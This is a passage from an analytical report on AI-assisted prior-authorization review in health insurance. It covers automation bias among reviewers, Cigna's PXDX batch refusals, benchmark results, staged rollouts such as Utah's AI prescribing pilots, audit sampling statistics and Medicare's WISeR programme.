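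They then recruited members of the public to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and analysed the answers of 226 people. One group saw an even mix, another saw nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one, and the third saw the reverse. Nobody received feedback. People who saw an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw mostly smooth galaxies. People who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse on the non-smooth ones than the even-mix group.

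Participants did worse on what was common, which is surprising because people in airport screening and mammography tend to miss things that are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, as students do when the answer to five exam questions in a row is "B". Consistent with this explanation, people in the uneven groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run, but this analysis was exploratory.

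The effect may not carry over from amateurs looking at galaxies to nurses reading files, because the tasks differ and nurses eventually learn what mix to expect. If it does, it would count against valid requests. For example, if 90% of the requests in the queue meet the criteria, a nurse who has approved 15 in a row may feel she ought to find something wrong with the next one. The easiest remedy, which Pesenti and colleagues also suggest, is to tell reviewers that the mix of cases they receive may be uneven.

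### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The best-known case of review in name only predates language models. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which handled claims for care that patients had already received. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening any patient's file. According to internal documents, Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse 50.

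Those refusals would have occupied about 357 people full time at the hypothetical nurses' pace of 21 a day. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. The savings came partly from avoiding that expense. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal PXDX refusals in general.

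One patient who did appeal, a physician, had been billed $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna (2023) replied that PXDX was simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the system paid the vast majority of claims automatically, and that refusals through it made up less than 1% of all claims. It added that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment, and that most patients owed nothing extra. Cigna also told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

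This defence is partly fair, because a mismatch between two codes may not need 23 minutes of anybody's time. But a doctor who signs off in 1.2 seconds adds nothing if the software's answer is good enough to stand alone, and has too little time to correct the answer if it isn't.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefits. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving Cigna until 11 January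 2027 to oppose that request. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Other health plans besides Cigna also approve cases in batches. Knight, writing for a software vendor with an interest in the matter, describes large plans where reviewers study the complex recommendations, check the lower-risk ones for irregularities and approve the batch. The record then contains the reviewer's name and the time of approval, which may formally satisfy a legal duty of human review but can't show that anyone considered the patient.

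### What to show the reviewer, and when

The evidence is weaker than one might expect for an obvious precaution, having the nurse record her own judgement before she sees the system's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's diagnosis either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher.

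However, the AI scored 87% alone and the clinicians scored 75% without it, so following its advice usually helped. An insurer sends a nurse the requests on which its system is least reliable, so it may matter more there whether the nurse sees the system's answer before making a judgement. Pesenti and colleagues cite a study by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which people who saw the model's prediction on deferred cases shifted towards it. But the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study had already given their own answers, and they still gave up about a third of their correct ones when the system disagreed.

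Recording the nurse's judgement first also lets the insurer see when she changed her mind and whether she was right to. The insurer could reasonably require this for any request heading towards a refusal and for a sample of the rest. The system should also finish its own assessment before it receives hers. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the clinicians' answers influenced it anyway.

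Another option is to show evidence without a recommendation, which many clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey preferred for unfamiliar cases. None of the experiments described here tested that display by itself, but the results on explanations give some reason to leave the recommendation out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm.

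*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people defer more to a system when its answer is harder to check. For the MRI request, this is a reason to put the policy's wording beside the doctor's sentence, with a link to the page it came from and any passage that supports the opposite conclusion. The nurse can then see for herself that the sentence contains no dates.

Telling reviewers why they were sent a case also seems promising. The nearest evidence is a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation,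 averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both additions together, so the traffic light may not account for all of the improvement. The light would also turn green whenever the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, and different models often make the same mistakes. A specific reason, such as "the doctor's and physiotherapist's notes conflict", gives the nurse something to check even if every model has misread the file. The routing record already contains that reason, so showing it would take almost no extra work, although none of these studies tested doing so.

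### Test cases, daily limits and matching

The insurer could measure how many failing requests its nurses miss by inserting requests with known answers into the queue. This might also keep the nurses alert, if the prevalence effect applies and they overlook failures because they see so few. The galaxy experiment suggests otherwise, so this second benefit is less certain than the first.

Three test cases a day would raise the nurses' daily load from 150 to 153 cases and, by the formula above, the average time to a decision from 27 to 32 minutes. The team would see 60 test cases a month. If it missed 12 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 10% and 30%. Each nurse would see only seven or eight, far too few to judge her performance. The test cases should include valid requests as well as failing ones, or the nurses will learn to reject odd-looking files.

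A daily limit is supposed to protect quality by giving reviewers time to read. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred, which stayed at about 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. These were descriptive figures from a reduced sample, so they offer only modest support for a limit. The Cigna case is a better argument for monitoring speed, because the company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had cleared. The invented insurer caps each nurse at 21 reviews a day. It also checks any refusal that a specialist signed in less time than it takes to open the file.

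The last choice is who reviews the case. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
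|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were good, the three groups performed almost equally well. An insurer that compared its reviewers on ordinary requests might conclude that experience hardly mattered, and miss the difference on requests where the system is wrong. Experience reduced errors when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group was still wrong more often than right in those cases.

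Matching each case to the right specialist also makes waits longer. Suppose the insurer's physicians can decide 12 requests a day and 10 arrive. If any physician can take any request, the queueing formula gives an average of half a working day from request to decision. If the insurer splits the same physicians and requests evenly among five specialties, each group can decide 2.4 requests a day and receives two, and the average rises to two and a half days. A company the size of EviCore can use narrow specialties without long waits because each one has plenty of cases and doctors.

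A smaller insurer should save strict matching for decisions that need it, such as refusing spinal surgery, and let any suitably qualified physician review the rest. If the spine specialist is away when the request with the conflicting notes arrives, another physician can still phone the family doctor that afternoon and ask whether the patient can lift her foot.

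## Testing the policy and auditing it in use

Much of the invented insurer's routing policy still depends on estimates, such as its nurses missing 20% of failing requests. The insurer can test the policy in this order:

1. Several clinicians independently judge a set of past requests, which becomes the reference set.
2. The system replays those requests and a larger batch of old ones.
3. The system runs silently on live requests while staff decide them as before.
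4. The insurer lets the system act on a few kinds of request, then on more.
5. Qualified staff recheck a random sample from every route each month.
6. If results fall below limits set in advance, requests go back to human review.

### Building the reference set

For its reference set, the insurer needs new judgements from clinicians who see neither its past decision nor the system's answer. Using the insurer's own past decisions would be cheaper, but a system that copied every old mistake would then get a perfect score.

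*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle insurance claims, shows how to check such judgements. Four claims experts worked in two pairs. The members of each pair judged the same claims separately, without the reference answers, and agreed on about 91% of the individual questions. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

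The first pair agreed 91.5% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 52.4% agreement, so κ was 0.82. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

At the invented insurer, two clinicians decide each request and choose its route, and a third resolves any disagreement. If the clinicians disagree because a criterion is ambiguous, the request stays in the set, with human review as the correct route. Public benchmarks tend to exclude such cases. For χ-Bench, Chen and colleagues kept a case only if a cited policy section supported every expected action, which makes scoring fairer but leaves cases that are more clear-cut than real ones.

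A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 20 that should go to a specialist. The insurer should therefore sample extra requests from the routes that receive few, then weight the results by each route's actual share of requests. It should also withhold part of the test set from the developers, because repeated tuning on the same requests raises the score without necessarily improving the system.

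The reference answers will contain mistakes too. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect system will appear to be wrong 2% of the time, so someone has to recheck each apparent error.

### Measures for each route

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | Requests sent to the route first, out of all requests | It can change because the requests changed |
| Wrong approvals | Approvals that don't meet the criteria, out of the route's approvals | Patients rarely complain about them |
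| Wrong refusals | Refusals that meet the criteria, out of the route's refusals | Appeals reveal only some of them |
| Needless escalations | Requests passed to a more qualified reviewer than they needed, out of all those passed on | A quick approval by a specialist doesn't prove that the escalation was needless |
| Missed escalations | Requests the route decided that needed a more qualified reviewer, out of all it decided | Only a recheck of finished cases can find them |
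| Time to decision | Time from arrival to decision, including any hold | An average hides a few long waits |
| Holds resolved | Holds that ended because the named item arrived by the deadline, out of all holds | A loose definition would also count requests closed without an answer |

Overall accuracy can't replace these measures because the largest route dominates it. Suppose the insurer gets these results in a month (all figures are invented):

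| First route | Requests | Handled wrongly | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through processing | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% |
| Standard review | 300 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Clinical review | 3,000 | 90 | 3.0% |
| Specialist escalation | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| Hold | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 248 | 2.5% |

Overall accuracy is 97.5%, although the specialists get one request in five wrong. If they got half wrong, overall accuracy would fall only to 96.9%.

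### Error against share automated

The insurer also needs to see how errors change as it automates more. It ranks the labelled requests by score, then calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the score is useful, the error rate starts low and rises as the share grows to include more doubtful requests. A flat error rate means the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

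The three thresholds the insurer tried earlier on 999 requests give three points on this curve. The last column covers only the requests that each row adds to the one above.

| Threshold | Approved by the system | Wrong approvals | Error rate | Error rate among the added requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 450 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 20 | 2.9% | 11.0% |

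Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 100 approvals, of which 11 are wrong, even though the average error rate is only 2.9%. Under the earlier cost formula, a back scan request should go to a nurse once its chance of failing the criteria passes 9.0%. If all these requests were for back scans, the insurer should not lower the threshold below 0.95.

### What public benchmarks add

A public benchmark can help an insurer choose which systems to test. χ-Bench, from May 2026, has 75 tasks, split equally among insurers, clinics and care managers. The best of 30 combinations of model and software, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of all tasks. The 41.3% mentioned earlier covers only the insurer tasks.

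Chen and colleagues ran each task three times, and their results are a good reason to replay requests more than once. Opus 4.6 completed 40% of the insurer's tasks on all three attempts, almost the same as its average. GPT-5.5 averaged 32% but completed only 12% on all three, so a single test could have shown it completing tasks that it failed on other attempts.

Workload also affected GPT-5.5's score, which fell from 32.0% to 2.7% when the model had to handle all 25 insurer tasks in one session. When one agent played the clinic and another the insurer, the two completed none of 23 requests correctly from end to end.

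Only five of the 25 insurer tasks should end in a hold, too few to measure how well agents hold cases correctly. Even a perfect score on five tasks would be consistent with a true success rate of 55%. The clinic tasks are more informative because 17 of the 25 need further documents or evidence. Agents completed only about 2% of those.

A follow-up in September 2026 got much higher scores. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 extra guidance. For the clinic and insurer tasks, the guidance included a description of what each finished case should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards but not on the answer key. The model completed 41 of the 75 tasks (54.7%).

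The improvement didn't extend to the insurer's work. Opus 5 completed 18 of the clinic's 25 tasks and 14 of the care manager's, but only nine (36%) of the insurer's, slightly below Opus 4.6's rate without the guidance. With one attempt at each of 25 tasks, the true rate for the insurer's work could be from about 20% to 55%, so the result isn't evidence of a decline.

Johnson and Naimi ran that test outside the benchmark's official leaderboard. The entry they submitted to the leaderboard used Opus 4.8 with a more general procedure and completed 28 of 75 tasks, including four of the insurer's. On the clinic tasks, they report 84% when they ran the model five times and selected one answer, against 68% for a single attempt. An insurer comparing vendors should ask whether each figure comes from a single attempt or from an answer selected from several.

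*InsClaimBench*, from October 2026, has 3,780 synthetic claims for motor, property and health insurance. The six models tested made the correct payment decision on 74% to 80% of claims overall, but on only 65% to 74% of medical claims. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly, but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. The average claim has about 23 rules, and independent errors would leave about 35% of claims entirely right, so the model's errors hardly clustered within claims.

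In 48% of claims, GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one rule wrong but still made the right payment decision, partly because the test asked for the rules and the decision separately. This gives insurers a reason to check the model's findings on each rule as well as its decision, since a misread rule that does no harm in one claim may cause a wrong approval in another.

*InsClaimBench* includes pairs of claims that differ in a few facts, and these are the most useful part for an insurer to copy. When the change should have reversed the answer to a larger question, such as whether the policy covers the loss, models that had answered the original correctly got the altered version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. An insurer could take an approved MRI request, change seven weeks of physiotherapy to four, and check that the system no longer approves it.

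### Replay and silent running

When the insurer replays old requests, the system should receive only the documents that staff had at the time. Otherwise, a file that was once on hold will include the attendance record that arrived later, and the replay won't test whether the system can detect that it was missing. The insurer should also replay all the requests from some days in order of arrival, to see how many would reach the nurses at once.

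In a silent run, the system processes live requests and stores its answers where the reviewers can't see them. This exposes problems that old files may not, such as a clinic's new fax layout or a service that times out on Monday mornings. If the system and the staff disagree about a request, a clinician decides it again without knowing which answer was the system's.

That clinician also needs a random sample of the requests on which the system and staff agree. Suppose they agree on 9,400 of 10,000 requests, and both are wrong on 2% of those. The insurer would miss 188 errors by looking only at the disagreements.

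A silent run can't show whether nurses will rely on the system's answers once they see them, or whether clinics will change what they write.

### Staged release: the Utah pilot

Nolla Health's pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, is a good example of staged release. Its AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes from a list of eight creams and gels. The stages below come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The last column gives the highest plausible error rate if physicians found no errors.

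| Patients | Physicians' check | 95% upper limit if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out | 3.0% |
| Next 400 | Every week, after the prescriptions go out | 0.7% |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month | 3.0% for any month with 100 checks |

The upper limit comes from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

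p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. A clean record for all 500 patients in the first two stages would put the limit at 0.6%.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and no missed "hard stops". Hard stops are conditions, such as pregnancy, in which the system must block the prescription or pass the patient to a person.

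One hundred patients are too few to apply the 95% standard reliably. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests. If its true agreement rate is 96%, it has a 21% chance of falling below 95% in a sample of 100. A worse system with a true rate of 92% has an 18% chance of passing. With 500 patients, the worse system would pass less than 1% of the time, though the better one would still fail about 10% of the time. The state's page refers to "hundreds of cases", which would be a sounder basis for the decision than the first 100 patients.

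The hard stops are even harder to test, because only some patients have one. If 5% do, the first 100 patients will include about five. Catching all five would still be consistent with a system that misses up to 45% of them, and catching all 25 among the first 500 would lower that limit only to 11%. A company can test this far better before launch, using 300 made-up patients who each have a hard stop. Utah also has outside auditors stress-test the safeguards.

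The later checks are less likely to catch a fault when prescription volume is low. If Nolla issues 200 prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample contains 20, and a fault that affects 1% of prescriptions would have an 18% chance of appearing in it. Physicians also review every reported adverse event, which helps catch harms that patients notice.

Utah has already tightened a similar rule for Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. Under the old rule, a group could have advanced with only ten prescriptions of its own.

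It also matters who does the checking. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data for its first published results, and that Utah has begun an independent review.

The hypothetical insurer could start with complete requests for adult back scans. A nurse would check the first 300 approvals before the letters went out, and the next 1,000 within a week of sending them. Each service added later would go through the same stages. A service that missed its target would stay at its current stage, however long the other services had been running.

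### The monthly audit

After release, the insurer rechecks a random 5% of its 6,000 automatic approvals each month, or 300 cases. This table shows what different results would mean, using a one-sided 95% limit.

| Errors found in 300 | Rate in the sample | Upper limit on the true rate | Wrong approvals a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 60 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 94 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 125 |
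| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 208 |

If the auditors find two errors in a sample of 300 cases, the limit is the error rate at which they would have a 5% chance of finding two or fewer. A month in which they find no errors is good news, but the insurer may still have made 60 wrong approvals. Its tests found a 1.5% error rate, so it should expect four or five errors in each sample. If the auditors keep finding none, the insurer should check whether they are reading the files.

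Sampling a fixed percentage of cases works badly for small routes. Five per cent of the 200 requests that go first to a specialist is ten cases, and finding no errors in ten is consistent with a true error rate of 26%. The insurer should instead set a number of cases to sample from each route, and combine several months if a route has too few.

Auditors should receive these files mixed with others, without seeing the earlier decision. A second auditor should check each error the first one reports, because an auditor who wrongly faults 1% of good approvals would add about three false errors to a sample of 300. At 21 files a day, the first reading alone takes a nurse 14 working days a month, and the insurer has to staff for that time.

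### Why appeals mislead

Appeals can't replace an audit, even though the insurer gets them without having to draw a sample, because only the refusals that patients appeal get rechecked. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and 80 of those appeals succeed. The success rate is 80%, but nobody has rechecked the other 900 refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% (80 in 1,000), if those 900 were all right, to 98% (980 in 1,000), if they were all wrong.

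The real figures for Medicare Advantage give almost the same range. In 2024 its insurers refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. If every successful appeal corrected a wrong refusal, the share of wrong refusals was between 9% and 98%.

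Even the lower figure may be too high, because new documents can win an appeal. An executive at Duly Health and Care, a medical group in Illinois, told Bloomberg that about 60% of the appeals the group won involved administrative problems such as missing records, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed*. Auditors should ask whether the evidence in the file supported the refusal, and separately whether the patient qualified. A refusal that the file didn't support points to a bad decision. If the file supported the refusal but the patient did qualify, the insurer probably should have held the request.

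Appeal success rates also vary widely between plans and services. In 2025 data from five large insurers, patients won about half their appeals overall and up to nine in ten in some plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Government investigators studied the 19 largest Medicare Advantage companies' refusals of post-hospital care in June 2024. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that the companies refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and later reversed 36% of those refusals on appeal. The investigators said they couldn't tell from the data alone how many refusals were inappropriate.

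A small random sample would help much more. If a physician rechecks a random 100 of the insurer's 900 unappealed refusals and finds that 20 were wrong, the true error rate among the 900 is probably between 13% and 29%. Adding the 80 successful appeals, assumed here to be real errors, puts the share of all refusals that were wrong between 20% and 34%, a range of 14 percentage points instead of 90.

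### Comparing groups of patients

The monthly sample is too small to measure the error rate in each group of patients. If 5% of the automatic approvals are for patients whose notes are in Spanish, the monthly sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Finding no errors in 15 cases is consistent with an error rate as high as 18%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the insurer needs 59 cases without an error, so it has to draw extra cases from that group.

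Refusal rates alone are a poor test of fairness. Suppose the insurer refuses 10% of requests from each of two groups. In the first group, 10% of requests fail the criteria, so every refusal could be right. In the second, only 4% fail, so the insurer must be wrongly refusing at least 6% of requests. For a fairer comparison, the insurer can look only at requests that meet the criteria and compare the share it approves automatically in each group, the share it wrongly refuses, and how long patients wait.

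The insurer can also use the paired method from *InsClaimBench*, changing a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, and checking that the route stays the same. This wouldn't detect the problem in the earlier example of the two clinics, where the software approved fewer valid requests from the clinic with untidy notes. To find that, the insurer needs to compare real requests by clinic.

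With enough comparisons, chance alone will make some group look badly treated. If the insurer tests 20 groups, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The insurer can find out whether a difference is real by testing a fresh sample from that group. Meanwhile, it can send the group's doubtful requests to a nurse.

### When policies and documents change

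The insurer should rerun the reference set whenever it changes the model, its instructions or a coverage policy. If a policy changes, clinicians must first rejudge the affected requests under the new wording. Otherwise, the system will score well for following the old rule.

The error rate can change for reasons outside the system. UnitedHealthcare says it is cutting the volume of its prior authorizations by 30%, starting in October, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Suppose the invented insurer stops requiring authorization for its easier services, which account for 3,000 of its 6,000 automatic approvals but only 15 of the 90 wrong ones. The other 3,000 approvals include 75 wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, although the system works as before. Tracking each service's error rate separately would prevent a false alarm.

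The share of cases on each route is a useful early warning because the insurer can calculate it daily without an audit. With 10,000 requests a month, chance alone would rarely move the straight-through share more than one percentage point from 60%. A jump to 64% means something has changed, such as a large clinic adopting a better form or a software update stopping the system from reading the physiotherapists' notes. The insurer can narrow down the cause by comparing clinics, record systems and types of doubt before and after the jump.

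### When clinics learn what works

As clinics learn which sentences get a scan approved, some may use them for patients who never had the therapy. The monthly auditor can't detect this from the letter alone, because a false statement may satisfy every criterion. For some of the 300 cases, the auditor should also check the insurer's payment records or ask the physiotherapy clinic for its attendance record. If 50 such checks find no false statements, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, so the insurer should add cases from clinics whose letters have changed suddenly. For example, the phrase "completed six weeks of physical therapy" might go from 10% of a clinic's letters to 40% while its patients' physiotherapy claims stay level. Such a change is a good reason to ask for records, though it doesn't prove dishonesty, since some patients exercise at home or pay for therapy themselves.

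The insurer can also look for requests resubmitted after a hold or refusal with one sentence changed and no new document. A nurse should review those, even if the new version passes every automatic check. Finally, the insurer can have a nurse review a random 2% of non-urgent requests that qualify for automatic approval before approving them. That would add 120 reviews a month, and no wording could then guarantee approval without human review.

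The insurer's own staff and vendors also respond to incentives. A vendor that earns a fee for each automatic approval gains by escalating less. Utah's agreements are meant to keep companies from gaining this way, and an insurer could put the same condition in its contracts.

### Conditions for stopping

The insurer should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody is under pressure from a backlog. In Utah's pilots, a company must report a critical failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

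The invented insurer has these rules:

- If the system approves a request and closes the file despite a sign of danger, automatic approval of that service stops the same day.
- If the monthly audit finds nine or more wrong approvals in 300, automatic approval stops for the services responsible.
- If the system fails the reference test after a change, the insurer restores the previous version, or sends the affected requests to nurses if the old version no longer fits the policy.

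The threshold of nine errors is a compromise, because a lower one would catch problems sooner but stop a good system more often. At the expected error rate of 1.5%, a monthly sample would contain nine or more errors by chance about 4% of the time, or roughly once in two years. If the true rate doubled to 3%, a given month's sample would reach nine errors only slightly more than half the time. The insurer therefore also reviews the last three months together.

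Stopping all automatic approvals at once would create a dangerous backlog. Returning all 6,000 to the nurses would add 300 requests a day to their usual 150, and the team can finish only 168. Within a week, urgent requests could be waiting behind more than 1,000 others. The insurer therefore pauses one service at a time and keeps a contract with outside nurses for larger failures. If they can't keep up either, it waives the approval requirement for low-risk scans until the system is working again, and accepts that it will pay for some scans that don't meet its criteria.

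## What happened where such routing was used

The invented insurer's approve-only rule closely resembles one in traditional Medicare, the part of the programme in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until 1 January 2026, when CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR), a test due to run until the end of 2031. Laboratories and screening programmes also use software to sort cases, and researchers have measured the results there much better.

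### How WISeR routes a request

CMS assigned one company to each of six states. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The companies review 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes (bioengineered coverings for wounds that won't heal). Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on these services in 2024, and their average cost per service had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. CMS left out emergency care and treatments that can't safely wait.

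A doctor can skip prior authorization and treat the patient first. Medicare's payment contractor then suspends the claim, and the company asks for the medical records. If the doctor doesn't send them within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim.

For doctors who do ask first, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out four possible answers.

| Answer | When the company gives it | Must a clinician confirm it? | What the doctor can do next |
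|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional affirmation | The request meets Medicare's criteria | No | Treat the patient; the answer is valid for 120 days |
| Non-affirmation | The request fails the criteria, contains technical errors or has too little information | Yes | Resubmit any number of times, or treat anyway and appeal once Medicare denies the claim |
| Partial affirmation | Some procedure codes meet the criteria and others don't | Yes, for the refused codes | Resubmit only the refused codes |
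| Dismissal | Basic data are missing, or the request is a duplicate or outside the programme | No, and nobody reviews medical need | Send a new request, if the service is covered by WISeR |

The guide doesn't mention automatic affirmation, but it requires a clinician to confirm only refusals, and at least two of the companies have described using software to approve requests. A doctor who resubmits can also ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

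WISeR has no option to hold a request. If the invented MRI request without treatment dates went through WISeR, the company could issue a non-affirmation, and the doctor would have to find the dates and submit the request again. A refusal rate under WISeR therefore includes both patients who don't qualify and patients whose paperwork is incomplete. Unlimited resubmission makes the lack of a hold less serious, but the doctor's office still has to keep track of the missing item and its deadline.

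Doctors can also earn an exemption from review, lasting at least a year, by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% affirmed. Ten requests are too few for this test. A doctor whose requests deserve approval only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten affirmed, even if the company judges every one correctly.

### What the companies are paid for

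The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves. For each non-affirmation that counts, the payment is

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average Medicare spending on the service in that area. The discount removes savings that Medicare's contractors were already making before WISeR. The quality multiplier depends on measures such as accuracy and timeliness. It is 100% for good scores and 90% for the worst.

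Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that Medicare pays an average of $380 for one kind of steroid injection outside a hospital. If that is the benchmark and no discount applies, the company earns $95 for a refusal, or $85.50 with the worst quality score, and nothing for an approval.

CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR. CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that several safeguards discourage improper refusals. A company gets at most one payment per patient and service, bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission, and loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a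 company.

These safeguards work better for cheap services than for expensive ones. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests, and 80 of the doctors resubmit and win while 20 give up. If each clinical review costs $25, as it does at the invented insurer, the 180 reviews cost $4,500. For the steroid injection, the company earns only $1,900 from the 20 abandoned requests, so it loses money on the wrong refusals. For skin substitutes at the 2024 average price, it earns $106,000, and the wrong refusals would still be profitable after a 10% cut for poor quality. Medicare has since changed how it pays for skin substitutes, so the real figure will differ.

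The invented insurer's cost formula had the same flaw when it counted a wrong refusal as a saving.

### The first months

Much of what is known about WISeR's early months comes from a lawsuit. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records, arguing in its *Complaint* (2026) that the public couldn't tell whether the programme had adequate safeguards. CMS has since released about 1,800 pages.

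EFF reports that the first 1,000 pages include status reports in which companies missed the three-day limit for many requests, and that one request waited 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* gives an approval rate of 47% up to 30 March for one contractor in Washington, the state Virtix serves.

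Approval was more common in Texas, where 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. These figures come from a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's complaint, which is quoted by AASM, an association for sleep medicine. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is weak because CMS picked the WISeR services for suspected misuse, so a lower approval rate is expected. The two Texas figures are more informative because they show that more than half of the 38% of requests that failed at first later passed.

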